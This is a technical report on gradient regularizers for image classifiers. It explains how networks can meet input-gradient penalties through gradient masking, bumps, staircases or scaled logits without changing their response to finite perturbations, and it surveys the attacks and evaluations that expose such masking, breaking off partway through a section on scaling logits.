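# Gradient masking and manipulable saliency: how networks satisfy gradient regularizers without changing their behaviour

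## Input gradients, the penalties placed on them, and finite perturbations

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score for each class. Its input gradient is the vector of derivatives of its output, or of its training loss, with respect to those numbers at a particular input. A gradient regularizer is a term added to the training loss to make input gradients small or bring them close to a chosen map. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and researchers have since used it to make networks resist tampered inputs and to steer predictions away from misleading parts of an image.

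These aims concern finite perturbations, which are input changes of a stated, non-zero size, but a derivative describes only infinitesimal changes. This allows superficial satisfaction, in which a network meets a gradient condition at the points where training measures it, but its response to finite perturbations of a given size does not change. A closely related failure is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not help to find nearby inputs that change its output, although such inputs exist.

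### Two input gradients and the saliency map

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, distinguish two input gradients on this basis. The logit-gradient $\nabla_x z_k$ is the gradient of one class score before the softmax, and the loss-gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss. A formula that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out connects them. In compact form it reads

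$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\,\nabla_x z_k ,$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With two classes and a probability of 0.9 on the correct one, the loss-gradient is a tenth of the difference between the two logit-gradients. The weights in the formula always sum to zero, so anything that all the logit-gradients have in common cancels out. It follows that a condition on one kind of gradient need not constrain the other.

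A saliency map gives each input component a score that is meant to show how much the output depends on it. The simplest version comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which starts from a linear model. If a class score is $w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight measures the importance of the matching pixel. Near a given image, a deep network can be approximated by a linear function, its first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the components of the logit-gradient. The map shows the absolute value of the logit-gradient at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the three channels if the image is in colour. The paper uses logits because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives this definition before turning to methods that yield less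 noisy maps.

### Three kinds of gradient regularizer

The oldest kind penalises the size of the gradient. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added to the ordinary loss a term that depends on the derivatives of the network with respect to its input. Their reasoning was that small changes to a pattern should not change the output, and that a network with this property should do better on unseen data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived the method as a defence against tampered inputs. In their version, with the cross-entropy as the loss, training minimises

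$$L(x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x, y)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length. The aim here is robustness. Variants differ in the gradient they penalise: Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, shrink the logit-gradients of all classes together, in a second phase after normal training has finished.

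A more selective penalty applies only to components that someone has marked as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, motivate it with a medical case. A model for ranking pneumonia patients by risk learned that asthma lowers the risk, when asthma in fact raises it. In the training data, patients with asthma had received better care. Accuracy on similar data would not expose such an error, but an expert who saw which features mattered might. For each training input the expert supplies a mask $A$, with a 1 for every component that should not matter and a 0 elsewhere, and training adds the penalty

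$$\lambda \sum_{d} \Big( A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k \Big)^2 .$$

If the mask is all ones, the penalty is again on the size of the whole gradient. Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients of relevant components instead, but rejected this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. They aim for a network that is right for the right reasons. Their premise is that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should constrain the behaviour. Much of the later research bears on whether that premise holds.

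The third kind penalises the distance between the network's gradient and a target $g(x)$:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(\nabla_x f(x),\, g(x)\big),$$

where $f$ is the output in question and $D$ is some measure of distance. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, used it for cases where the true derivatives are available, for instance when a small network learns to imitate a large one. The small network then learns the large one's slopes as well as its outputs. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, took their targets from images instead. One of their recipes sets the target for a class to the difference between a representative image of that class and the current image, so that following the gradient should make the picture look more like the class. They measured distance by the angle between gradient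 and target. A gradient a hundred times too long scores as well as one of the right length, provided that it points the right way.

Target gradients also matter when one network evaluates what another produces. In reinforcement learning, a critic is a network that estimates how good a state or an action is, and a second network can improve by following the critic's gradient towards higher scores. If that gradient is wrong, the second network raises its score while moving away from what the score was supposed to measure. Czarnecki and colleagues cite earlier work that trained critics to match the derivatives of their targets as well as the values. The hope is that another system can then safely optimise the critic's score.

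### How double backpropagation trains a gradient

All of these penalties contain a derivative, and training has to differentiate them again, this time with respect to the network's weights. Double backpropagation does this in stages. A forward pass computes the loss, and an ordinary backward pass, continued to the input, gives the input gradient. The program computes the penalty from that gradient. A second backward pass then goes through the whole calculation, including the first backward pass, to find how each weight affects the penalty.

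In a network with one input, two weights and output $f = w_2 w_1 x$, the first backward pass gives $df/dx = w_1 w_2$, so the squared penalty is $w_1^2 w_2^2$. The penalty's derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $2 w_1 w_2^2$, so gradient descent on the penalty shrinks $w_1$. Drucker and Le Cun found that double backpropagation produced smaller weights than ordinary training.

A gradient penalty adds a moderate amount of computation to training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports five passes through the network per batch of images, against two for normal training. On the hardware used, a batch took 1.85 seconds instead of 0.75. Adversarial training, which searches for harmful perturbations during training and teaches the network to classify the perturbed images correctly, needed eight passes and 2.94 seconds with three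 search steps per batch. Gradient penalties take less computation because they are evaluated only at the training inputs, not at perturbed ones, and this saving is one reason for the continued interest in them.

### Perturbations and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies, within a stated distance of one it classifies correctly. The most common distance limit, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, lets the perturbation $\delta$ change each component of the input by at most $\epsilon$. For images, a typical $\epsilon$ is 4/255, or four steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

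Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation anyone has found within the limit. If the search is weak, it misses stronger perturbations and the figure is too high.

Searches of this kind go by the name of attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses the loss-gradient once. It moves every component by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

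$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each new point and pulling the result back inside the limit whenever it falls outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks against PGD and made it the standard test at the time.

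A gradient-free attack uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients cannot misdirect it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error, and repeats.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack.

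### From gradient size to the worst perturbation

The case for penalising gradient size rests on a short calculation. Write $g$ for the loss-gradient at $x$ and treat the loss as linear around that point. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the loss by

$$g \cdot \delta = g_1 \delta_1 + g_2 \delta_2 + \dots + g_d \delta_d .$$

If each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the components do not compete with one another, and each term reaches its maximum separately. The maximum of $g_i \delta_i$ is $\epsilon |g_i|$, at $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. Adding up the terms gives

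$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} g \cdot \delta = \epsilon \big(|g_1| + \dots + |g_d|\big) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries is its L1 norm, $\|g\|_1$, and the perturbation that attains the maximum is the FGSM step.

Suppose $g = (3, -4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The worst perturbation raises the first component and lowers the second, $\delta = (0.1, -0.1)$. The loss rises by $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$, which is 0.1 times the gradient's L1 norm of 7. If the limit instead caps the Euclidean length of $\delta$ at 0.1, the worst perturbation points along the gradient and the loss rises by 0.1 times the gradient's Euclidean norm of 5, or 0.5. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general rule that each way of limiting the perturbation has its own matching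 norm for the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that the same sum becomes large when there are many components. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 components. If each component of the loss-gradient has a magnitude of only 0.001, the gradient's L1 norm is about 150, and a perturbation of 4/255 per component can raise the linearised loss by about 2.4. That is enough to cut the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to below 0.1. Random noise of the same size per component would typically change the loss by less than 0.01, because its contributions mostly cancel.

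The identity also connects gradient penalties to adversarial training. Suppose training minimises the average of the loss on the clean input and the loss after an FGSM step. To first order, the second loss is $L + \epsilon \|g\|_1$, so the average is $L + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the added term is a gradient regularizer. The two methods are the same for small enough $\epsilon$.

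How well the linear approximation holds for a finite $\epsilon$ is an empirical question. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may dominate, though the first-order term did in their own experiments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) suggests that the approximation is less accurate. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the step from an image to its FGSM counterpart crossed more boundaries between linear pieces than a step in a random direction. The two findings are compatible, since the network's slope may change only a little at each boundary even when the step crosses many.

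Neither finding establishes what happens when training penalizes the gradient itself. Consider a classifier with one input and one weight, which gives the probability of class 1 as $1/(1 + e^{-wx})$. The training data are a point of class 1 at $x = 1$ and a point of class 0 at $x = -1$. The loss-gradient at either point has size 0.27 with $w = 1$ and 0.00045 with $w = 10$, so a gradient-norm penalty is almost zero for the second classifier. Yet both classifiers switch class at $x = 0$, so the smallest perturbation that causes an error is the same for both. If the input moves from 1 to $-0.5$, the linear formula for the second classifier predicts that the loss rises by 0.0007, but it actually rises by 5.0.

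Larger networks have far more freedom of this sort. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that for any finite set of inputs, some network with rectified linear units (ReLU, a common piecewise linear building block) takes any chosen values and gradients at those inputs. Zero gradients at every training point are therefore compatible with any set of training labels. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that training can reach such solutions. In a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network, an idealised form of gradient descent fits any given values and directional derivatives, provided that the inputs are far enough apart. Neither theorem shows that ordinary training on real images produces such a network, and reducing a penalty to near zero may well change behaviour, but a near-zero penalty alone does not show whether it has.

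## What the gradient at a point says about behaviour around it

The theorem of Czarnecki and colleagues implies that a network can have a zero input gradient at every training point and still give those points any labels. How strongly such a network responds to a finite perturbation depends on its curvature, which is how fast that gradient changes with the input.

### From one gradient to a finite change

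If the input moves in a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the output changes by the integral of the gradient along that line:

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla f(x+s\delta)\cdot\delta\;ds .$$

A gradient regularizer constrains the integrand only at $s=0$, the start of the path. Saying anything about the rest of the path requires a limit on the curvature. Suppose that the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, so that two inputs a distance $u$ apart have gradients that differ by at most $\beta u$. After a fraction $s$ of the path, the gradient has then moved by at most $\beta s\|\delta\|$ from its starting value. Putting this into the integral gives

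$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\;\le\;\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|\delta\|+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|^2 .$$

For a gradient of length 0.01 and a step of length 0.5, the first-order term is 0.005. With $\beta=0.1$, the second-order term is 0.0125, so the output can change by at most 0.0175. With $\beta=100$, the second-order term is 12.5 and the limit rises to 12.505. The function $0.01x+50x^2$ reaches that limit at $x=0.5$, although its slope at zero is 0.01.

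Many classifiers have no finite $\beta$. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps wherever the input crosses from one linear piece to the next, which is one reason why the choice of activation function matters for gradient penalties. Finlay and Oberman (2021), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, get around this by measuring the error of the linear approximation directly. They write $\ell(x)$ for the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct class, and define

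$$\omega(\epsilon)=\sup_{x,\;\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\delta ,$$

the largest amount by which $\ell$ can exceed its linear approximation within a distance $\epsilon$ of any input.

For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, they estimated the average length of the gradient of $\ell$ at 3.05, so a step of 0.5 along the gradient raises the linear approximation by about 1.5. They estimated $\omega(0.5)$ at 1.8, which is a worst case over images and directions, while 3.05 is an average. Still, the comparison suggests that the gradient at the starting point can miss as much of the response as it predicts.

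### What a small gradient guarantees

As long as $\ell(x)$ is negative, the network classifies $x$ correctly, and $-\ell(x)$ is its margin. Finlay and Oberman derive two guarantees from this. If $L$ is the greatest length the gradient of $\ell$ has at any input, then no perturbation shorter than the margin divided by $L$ can cause an error. The second guarantee uses the gradient at $x$ itself. No perturbation shorter than $\epsilon$ can cause an error if

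$$\|\nabla\ell(x)\|\,\epsilon+\omega(\epsilon)\;\le\;-\ell(x).$$

In the earlier example, with a margin of 1, the left-hand side is at most 0.0175 for $\beta=0.1$, so the input is safe against every step of up to 0.5. For $\beta=100$ the left-hand side may be as large as 12.505, so the inequality gives no guarantee. The inequality holds when the margin is large and both the gradient and $\omega$ are small. Ordinary training enlarges the margin and a gradient penalty shrinks the gradient, but neither acts directly on $\omega$.

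For networks with smooth activations, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, solve the curvature bound for the distance. With margin $\gamma$ and gradient length $b$, the safe radius is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b^2+2\beta\gamma}-b}{\beta},$$

provided that $\beta$ limits the curvature throughout that radius. A margin of 1 and a gradient of 0.01 give a radius of 4.4 when $\beta=0.1$, and 0.14 when $\beta=100$.

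These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an input that fails them may still be safe. In practice they are often loose. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the bound that uses $L$ gave an average safe distance of 0.006, while Finlay and Oberman's attacks needed perturbations of 0.12 on average. No one can compute $L$, $\omega$ or the maximum curvature exactly for a large network, so both groups estimated them from samples.

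### Changing the gradient at the training points alone

We derived the following construction for this report. It can set a function's gradient at chosen points to any value while changing the function only very close to those points.

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the training points and $t_i$ the gradient that the regularizer asks for at $x_i$, which may be zero. Choose a radius $r$ smaller than half the distance between the two closest training points. Let $B_i$ be a smooth bump that equals 1 close to $x_i$ and falls to 0 at distance $r$. Then define

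$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)-\sum_i B_i(x)\,\big(\nabla f(x_i)-t_i\big)\cdot(x-x_i).$$

At $x=x_i$ the factor $(x-x_i)$ is zero, so $\tilde f(x_i)=f(x_i)$. Near $x_i$ the bump equals 1, so the subtracted term is linear with gradient $\nabla f(x_i)-t_i$, which leaves $\tilde f$ with a gradient of exactly $t_i$ at $x_i$. Farther than $r$ from every training point, all the bumps are zero and $\tilde f$ equals $f$. Within $r$ of $x_i$, the output changes by at most $r\,\|\nabla f(x_i)-t_i\|$.

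The smaller $r$ is, the more sharply the new function must curve near $x_i$. Its gradient has to change from $t_i$ at the centre back to the gradient of $f$ at distance $r$, so somewhere in between it must change at a rate of about $\|\nabla f(x_i)-t_i\|/r$ or more. For $f(x)=x$ with a single training point at 0, a target of zero and a radius of 0.01, the new function is flat at 0 and still equals 0.5 at $x=0.5$, but its curvature reaches at least 100.

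The bump's radius can be much smaller than the perturbations that matter. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 4/255 in every component has a Euclidean length of about 6.1. If the bump has a radius of 0.1, such a perturbation leaves it after less than 2% of its path.

Networks can represent functions of this kind. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, prove that networks with at least two hidden layers and tanh activations can approximate any smooth function and its derivatives arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. If $f$ is smooth, some such network therefore has nearly the same values and gradients as $\tilde f$. A lemma in *Non-Uniqueness of Solutions in Neural Variational Methods* (2026) constructs a ReLU network that takes any chosen value at each of finitely many points and is exactly constant in a small region around each one. For the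 image size above, this network needs a depth of 19. *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* (2026) quotes a counterpart to the theorem of Czarnecki and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, but that result does not control the function between the points.

A network can also reach zero gradients with much less curvature, if its behaviour is free to change. Azagra, Le Gruyer and Mudarra (2017), in *Explicit formulas for $C^{1,1}$ and $C^{1,\omega}_{\textrm{conv}}$ extensions of $1$-jets*, give the smallest $\beta$ with which any function can take stated values and gradients at stated points. When all the gradients are zero, their formula reduces to the largest value of

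$$\frac{4\,|f(x_i)-f(x_j)|}{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}$$

over all pairs of points. Take two training points 10 apart whose outputs also differ by 10. A straight line between them has slope 1. The smoothest function with zero slope at both ends has a curvature of only 0.4, and a step of 1 from either point changes its output by 0.2 where the line would change it by 1. A bump of radius 0.1 on the straight line leaves the response to that step at 1, but needs a curvature of 10 or more. Both functions meet the gradient condition perfectly, and only the smoother one responds less to a step of 1. What a gradient penalty does to behaviour thus depends on how strongly training favours low curvature.

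### Goodfellow's staircase

A simpler device hides gradients at almost every input. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, passes each input component through a staircase before the network sees it:

$$h(x)=\frac{\mathrm{ceil}(cx)}{c}.$$

With $c=255$, the staircase rounds each component to one of the levels of an ordinary 8-bit image, and the network behaves almost as before. But each step is flat, so the slope is zero except at the jumps, where a randomly chosen input almost never falls.

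Goodfellow criticised CLEVER, a score that estimates the smallest perturbation that can change a network's answer. CLEVER measures gradient lengths at random points near an image, uses them to estimate the greatest gradient length in the neighbourhood, and divides the margin by this estimate. If the input passes through a staircase function before reaching the network, every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER gives a fragile network the same score as a constant function.

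One objection is that the theory behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump. Goodfellow answered this by replacing each jump with a steep linear ramp. The paper's illustration uses ramps one fifth as wide as a step, so the slope along a single component is zero at four points in five. Narrower ramps can make a non-zero slope as unlikely as desired. For images they need to be very narrow, because a sample has zero gradient only if none of its components lies on a ramp. With 150,528 components and a thousand samples, a ramp could take up at most about one part in 150 million of a step, and its slope would be about 150 million. Such a function meets the theory's conditions, but its ramps are too narrow for ordinary 32-bit numbers to resolve.

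Goodfellow's paper also describes how a trained network can come to look like a staircase by accident. A sigmoid unit far out on the flat end of its curve can have a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

Weng and colleagues replied that an evaluator who knows about the staircase can work around it. Since $h(x)$ is close to $x$, the evaluator can run the staircase forwards as usual and treat its slope as 1 when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier, placing either a coarser rounding, to 3 bits per colour channel, or JPEG compression in front of it. When the attack targeted the runner-up class, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 without any transformation, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with JPEG, so neither transformation made the network look more robust. They added that CLEVER works on logits, which avoids rounding to zero in the final softmax.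 The reply is convincing when the masking comes from a known, separate layer, but it helps less when the masking lies in the trained weights, where there is no layer to replace.

Random sampling can reveal a gradient hidden by a bump, but not one hidden by a staircase. In 150,528 dimensions, a ball twice as wide as a bump has practically none of its volume inside the bump, so almost all of CLEVER's random samples from such a ball would land outside the bump, where the gradients are the original ones.

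### Why the average slope cannot fall

Neither device changes the average slope along a line if the outputs at both ends stay the same. Dividing the path integral by the length of the step shows that this average equals the total change in output divided by the distance. Flattening one stretch of the line therefore requires a steeper stretch somewhere else.

With ramps one fifth as wide as a step, an original slope of 1 becomes 0 on four fifths of the line and 5 on the rest. The average slope is still 1, but the average squared slope, which most gradient penalties measure, rises from 1 to 5. A penalty measured all along the line would therefore be higher for the staircase than for the original function, and a constant slope would give the lowest possible value. Bumps and staircases lower the penalty only because training measures the gradient at a limited number of points.

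Measuring over a finite distance has a similar effect. Finlay and Oberman replaced the exact gradient in their penalty with a comparison between the loss at $x$ and the loss a short distance $h$ away along the gradient. A bump much narrower than $h$ does little to lower this penalty, since the comparison reaches beyond it. On CIFAR-10, with $h=0.01$ and their stronger setting, $\omega(0.5)$ fell from 1.8 to 0.02 and the average gradient length from 3.05 to 0.35. The exact gradient penalty with the same weight lowered them only to 1.31 and 2.75. However, error on unperturbed images rose from 4.4% to 20.3% with the finite comparison, while it stayed at 4.4% with the exact gradient.

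### Whether training finds such functions

The examples so far are functions that someone designed or proved to exist. The clearest evidence that training can produce such functions comes from physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which solve differential equations. For example, a PINN might take a position and a time and return the height of a wave. The training loss measures how far the network's derivatives are from satisfying the equation at a limited set of sampled points.

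Doumèche and colleagues give an example in which a network uses noisy observations to reconstruct the path of an object slowed by friction. They proved that, no matter how many points are sampled in training, some sequence of tanh networks brings the training loss to zero while the error over the whole path grows without limit. These networks approach functions made of flat pieces, with zero derivatives at the sampled points and steep jumps between those points.

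Ordinary training can produce a similar result. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, trained small networks on equations that physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) often fail to solve. On an equation describing a fast-moving wave, the training loss fell steadily, but the loss at 10,000 random test points stayed high, and the network returned zero over most of the region. Where the network violated the equation most, the error dipped at the training points and rose again between them.

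The number of points mattered, as expected from the argument about average slope. Earlier work had solved a wave equation with 10,201 sampled points and 64-bit precision. With the same precision but only 144 points, Andersen and Matsubara's network failed, and its error was again lowest exactly at the samples. It succeeded with 144 points once they added a penalty on the gradient of the error, which discourages a network from reducing its error only at the samples. On the equation with the fast-moving wave, an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights also removed the problem.

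Gradient-regularized image classifiers differ from these PINNs, which had only two inputs, an objective made up mostly of the derivative condition, and a very low loss by the end of training. An image classifier has far more empty space between its training points, which leaves more room for bumps. But its gradient penalty competes with a classification loss, and training usually stops much earlier.

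There is also evidence that training does not produce bumps by default. *Implicit Regularization in Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) reports that with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, a network's output runs almost straight from one training point to the next. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) studied networks that fit noisy data exactly. Doing so without harm requires a smooth function with a narrow spike at each data point, and they proved that very wide ReLU networks do not learn this shape. Networks trained by gradient descent did form the spikes once a tiny, fast sine wave was added to the activation function. These spikes correct a network's values rather than its gradients, but like bumps they are local corrections that leave the surroundings alone. However, none of these networks had a gradient penalty, which would reward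 a bump directly, and some training methods do teach networks to mask their gradients.

Sharp bumps may also require large weights. The networks in the proof by Doumèche and colleagues have weights that grow without limit. A suitable weight penalty, relaxed slowly as the number of sampled points increases, prevents the failure. But limiting the weights restrains sharpness less in deeper networks. Doumèche and colleagues show that in a tanh network with two hidden layers, the derivatives up to second order can grow as fast as the fifth power of the overall size of the weights. With ten hidden layers the exponent is 21, so a small increase in the weights could allow much sharper features.

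Even without a gradient penalty, gradients at the training data are a poor guide to gradients elsewhere. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the input gradients of trained image classifiers vary drastically with distance from the training data manifold, the surface that the training images are assumed to lie on or near.

### Large gradients with almost no effect

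The gap also runs the other way. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast sine wave to the loss:

$$\tilde L(x)=L(x)+\eta\,\sin\!\big(m(x_1+\dots+x_D)\big).$$

The loss changes by at most $\eta$ anywhere. Each component of the loss-gradient can change by up to $m\eta$, and the sum over all $D$ components by up to $m\eta D$. With $\eta=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while each gradient component can change by 10. For an image with 150,528 components, the linear formula would then predict that a perturbation of 4/255 per component raises the loss by more than 23,000.

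A gradient penalty would be large for this network because of a sine term that has no practical effect. A sine can also help satisfy a penalty. In one dimension, subtracting $\frac{f'(0)}{m}\sin(mx)$ makes the slope at 0 vanish and changes the output by at most $|f'(0)|/m$ anywhere. Like the bump, this adds curvature, here in proportion to $m$.

It is less clear whether trained networks contain such ripples. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that even slight noise from training could dominate the loss-gradient wherever a network is very confident, because the gradient there is close to zero. They did not measure the ripples.

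### A definition of superficial satisfaction

Let $f_0$ be a network trained without a gradient regularizer, and $f$ one with the same architecture and data trained with it. Choose a step size $\rho$, a tolerance $\tau$ for the gradient condition, and a tolerance $\kappa$ that is small compared with the changes in output that steps of size $\rho$ usually cause. Then $f$ satisfies the condition superficially at size $\rho$ if $f_0$ does not meet it and, for every training point $x_i$ and every perturbation $\delta$ of length $\rho$,

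$$D\big(\nabla f(x_i),t_i\big)\le\tau$$

$$\text{and}\quad \Big|\big[f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\big]-\big[f_0(x_i+\delta)-f_0(x_i)\big]\Big|\le\kappa .$$

The definition has to include the step size. A bump of radius 0.01 cancels the response to a step of 0.001, which is a real change at that size, but doesn't affect the response to a step of 0.5. The second condition is also stricter than most experiments can test. Two networks trained from different random starting weights never agree on every perturbation, so experiments usually compare a summary such as robust accuracy at size $\rho$.

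Three other outcomes can look similar from the outside:

| Outcome | Gradient condition at the training points | Response to steps of size $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial satisfaction | met | unchanged |
| Penalty too weak | not met | unchanged |
| Failure on test points | met | changed at training points, but not at test points |
| Flattening of the whole function | met | smaller everywhere, along with the margin |

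Measuring gradients on the training set is enough to identify a penalty that is too weak. Andersen and Matsubara saw an equivalent failure in a PINN for the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solutions have sharp boundaries. At 32-bit precision the training and test losses stalled together, and raising the precision solved the problem without any regularizer.

Failure on test points is ordinary overfitting, and it can occur even when the network's behaviour has changed at a finite distance from the training points. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), the networks were 1-Lipschitz, so their output could change by no more than their input did. After 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10, one of them was provably robust to perturbations of size 1 on nearly all training images, but it did much worse on test images at every perturbation size. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting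 in Adversarial Training* (2023) found that adversarial training similarly flattens the loss around the training points but not across the input space. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) found that, during training, the loss gradient itself shrank on training data but grew on test data.

It also matters which output the gradient is taken of. A network can meet a condition on its loss-gradient by becoming more confident, without any bumps, as the earlier one-weight classifier with $w=10$ does. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) notes that the gradient of the network's output may still be large.

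Flattening a network by dividing every logit by 100 also divides the logit-gradients and the response to every finite perturbation by 100, but the network still switches class at exactly the same inputs. Finlay and Oberman's first guarantee is unchanged, because it depends on the ratio of the margin to $L$, and both shrink by the same factor. They give the example of a defence that raises the temperature of the softmax, a number by which it divides the logits. This shrinks the gradients, but it also moves all the class probabilities towards equality, so the margin disappears. Robust accuracy alone cannot distinguish a flattened network from one with bumps, since it may be unchanged in both. Comparing the size of the response with that of the original network can, because only flattening shrinks it.

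## Gradient masking and the tests that detect it

Most attacks follow a network's gradients. When an attack fails, there may be no harmful perturbation within the size limit, or there may be one that the gradients don't lead to. Measured robust accuracy goes up in both cases, and researchers learned to tell them apart mainly by breaking published defences.

### From gradient masking to obfuscated gradients

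*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. The paper's attack needs no gradients from its target. The attacker queries the target for labels, trains a substitute network on them, computes FGSM perturbations on the substitute and gives the perturbed inputs to the target.

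Papernot and colleagues tried this on networks trained with FGSM examples. When the training perturbations had size 0.15 and the attack perturbations 0.3, FGSM fooled the network on 10% of inputs if it used the network's own gradients, and on 39% if it used the substitute's. With training perturbations of 0.3, the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. They concluded that defending against finite perturbations was more promising than against infinitesimal ones. They attacked only with FGSM, though, so an iterative attack might still have broken the second network.

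*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes masking that a network learns during training from masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. It calls the second kind obfuscated gradients and describes three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or a numerical error. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Like Goodfellow's staircase, the encoding changes in steps, and attackers can get around it in much the same way, by using a smooth approximation.

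Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the input or the network at test time. A gradient from one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws.

Vanishing or exploding gradients typically arise when a defence runs a long computation before classifying, such as a repeated search for a cleaner version of the image. The gradient is then a product of many derivatives, which becomes too small or too large to use. The attacker can approximate the cleaning step, or search only among images that that step would leave unchanged.

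Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that were presented as robust, without a proof, against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, which a later attack cut to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding reduced robustness. The original evaluation contained a warning sign, since perturbations made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the direct attack did. A defence that randomly resized and padded images fell from 32.8% to zero. Its designers had dismissed an attack over more random draws as computationally impossible. PixelDefend, which moves each image towards more probable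 ones before classifying it, fell from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, a similar method, was the one defence that was only partially broken, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

### Scaling the logits

A network can mask its loss-gradient without any unusual component. Take two classes and let $m$ be the margin, the correct logit minus the wrong one. The formula that connects the two kinds of input gradient then becomes

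$$\nabla_x L=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\big(\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

At a margin of 5 the fraction is about 0.0067. Now multiply all logits by 10, which changes no predicted label. The margin is now 50 and the logit-gradients are ten times as long. Relative to the original logit-gradients, the factor is

$$\frac{10}{1+e^{50}}\approx 2\times10^{-21}.$$

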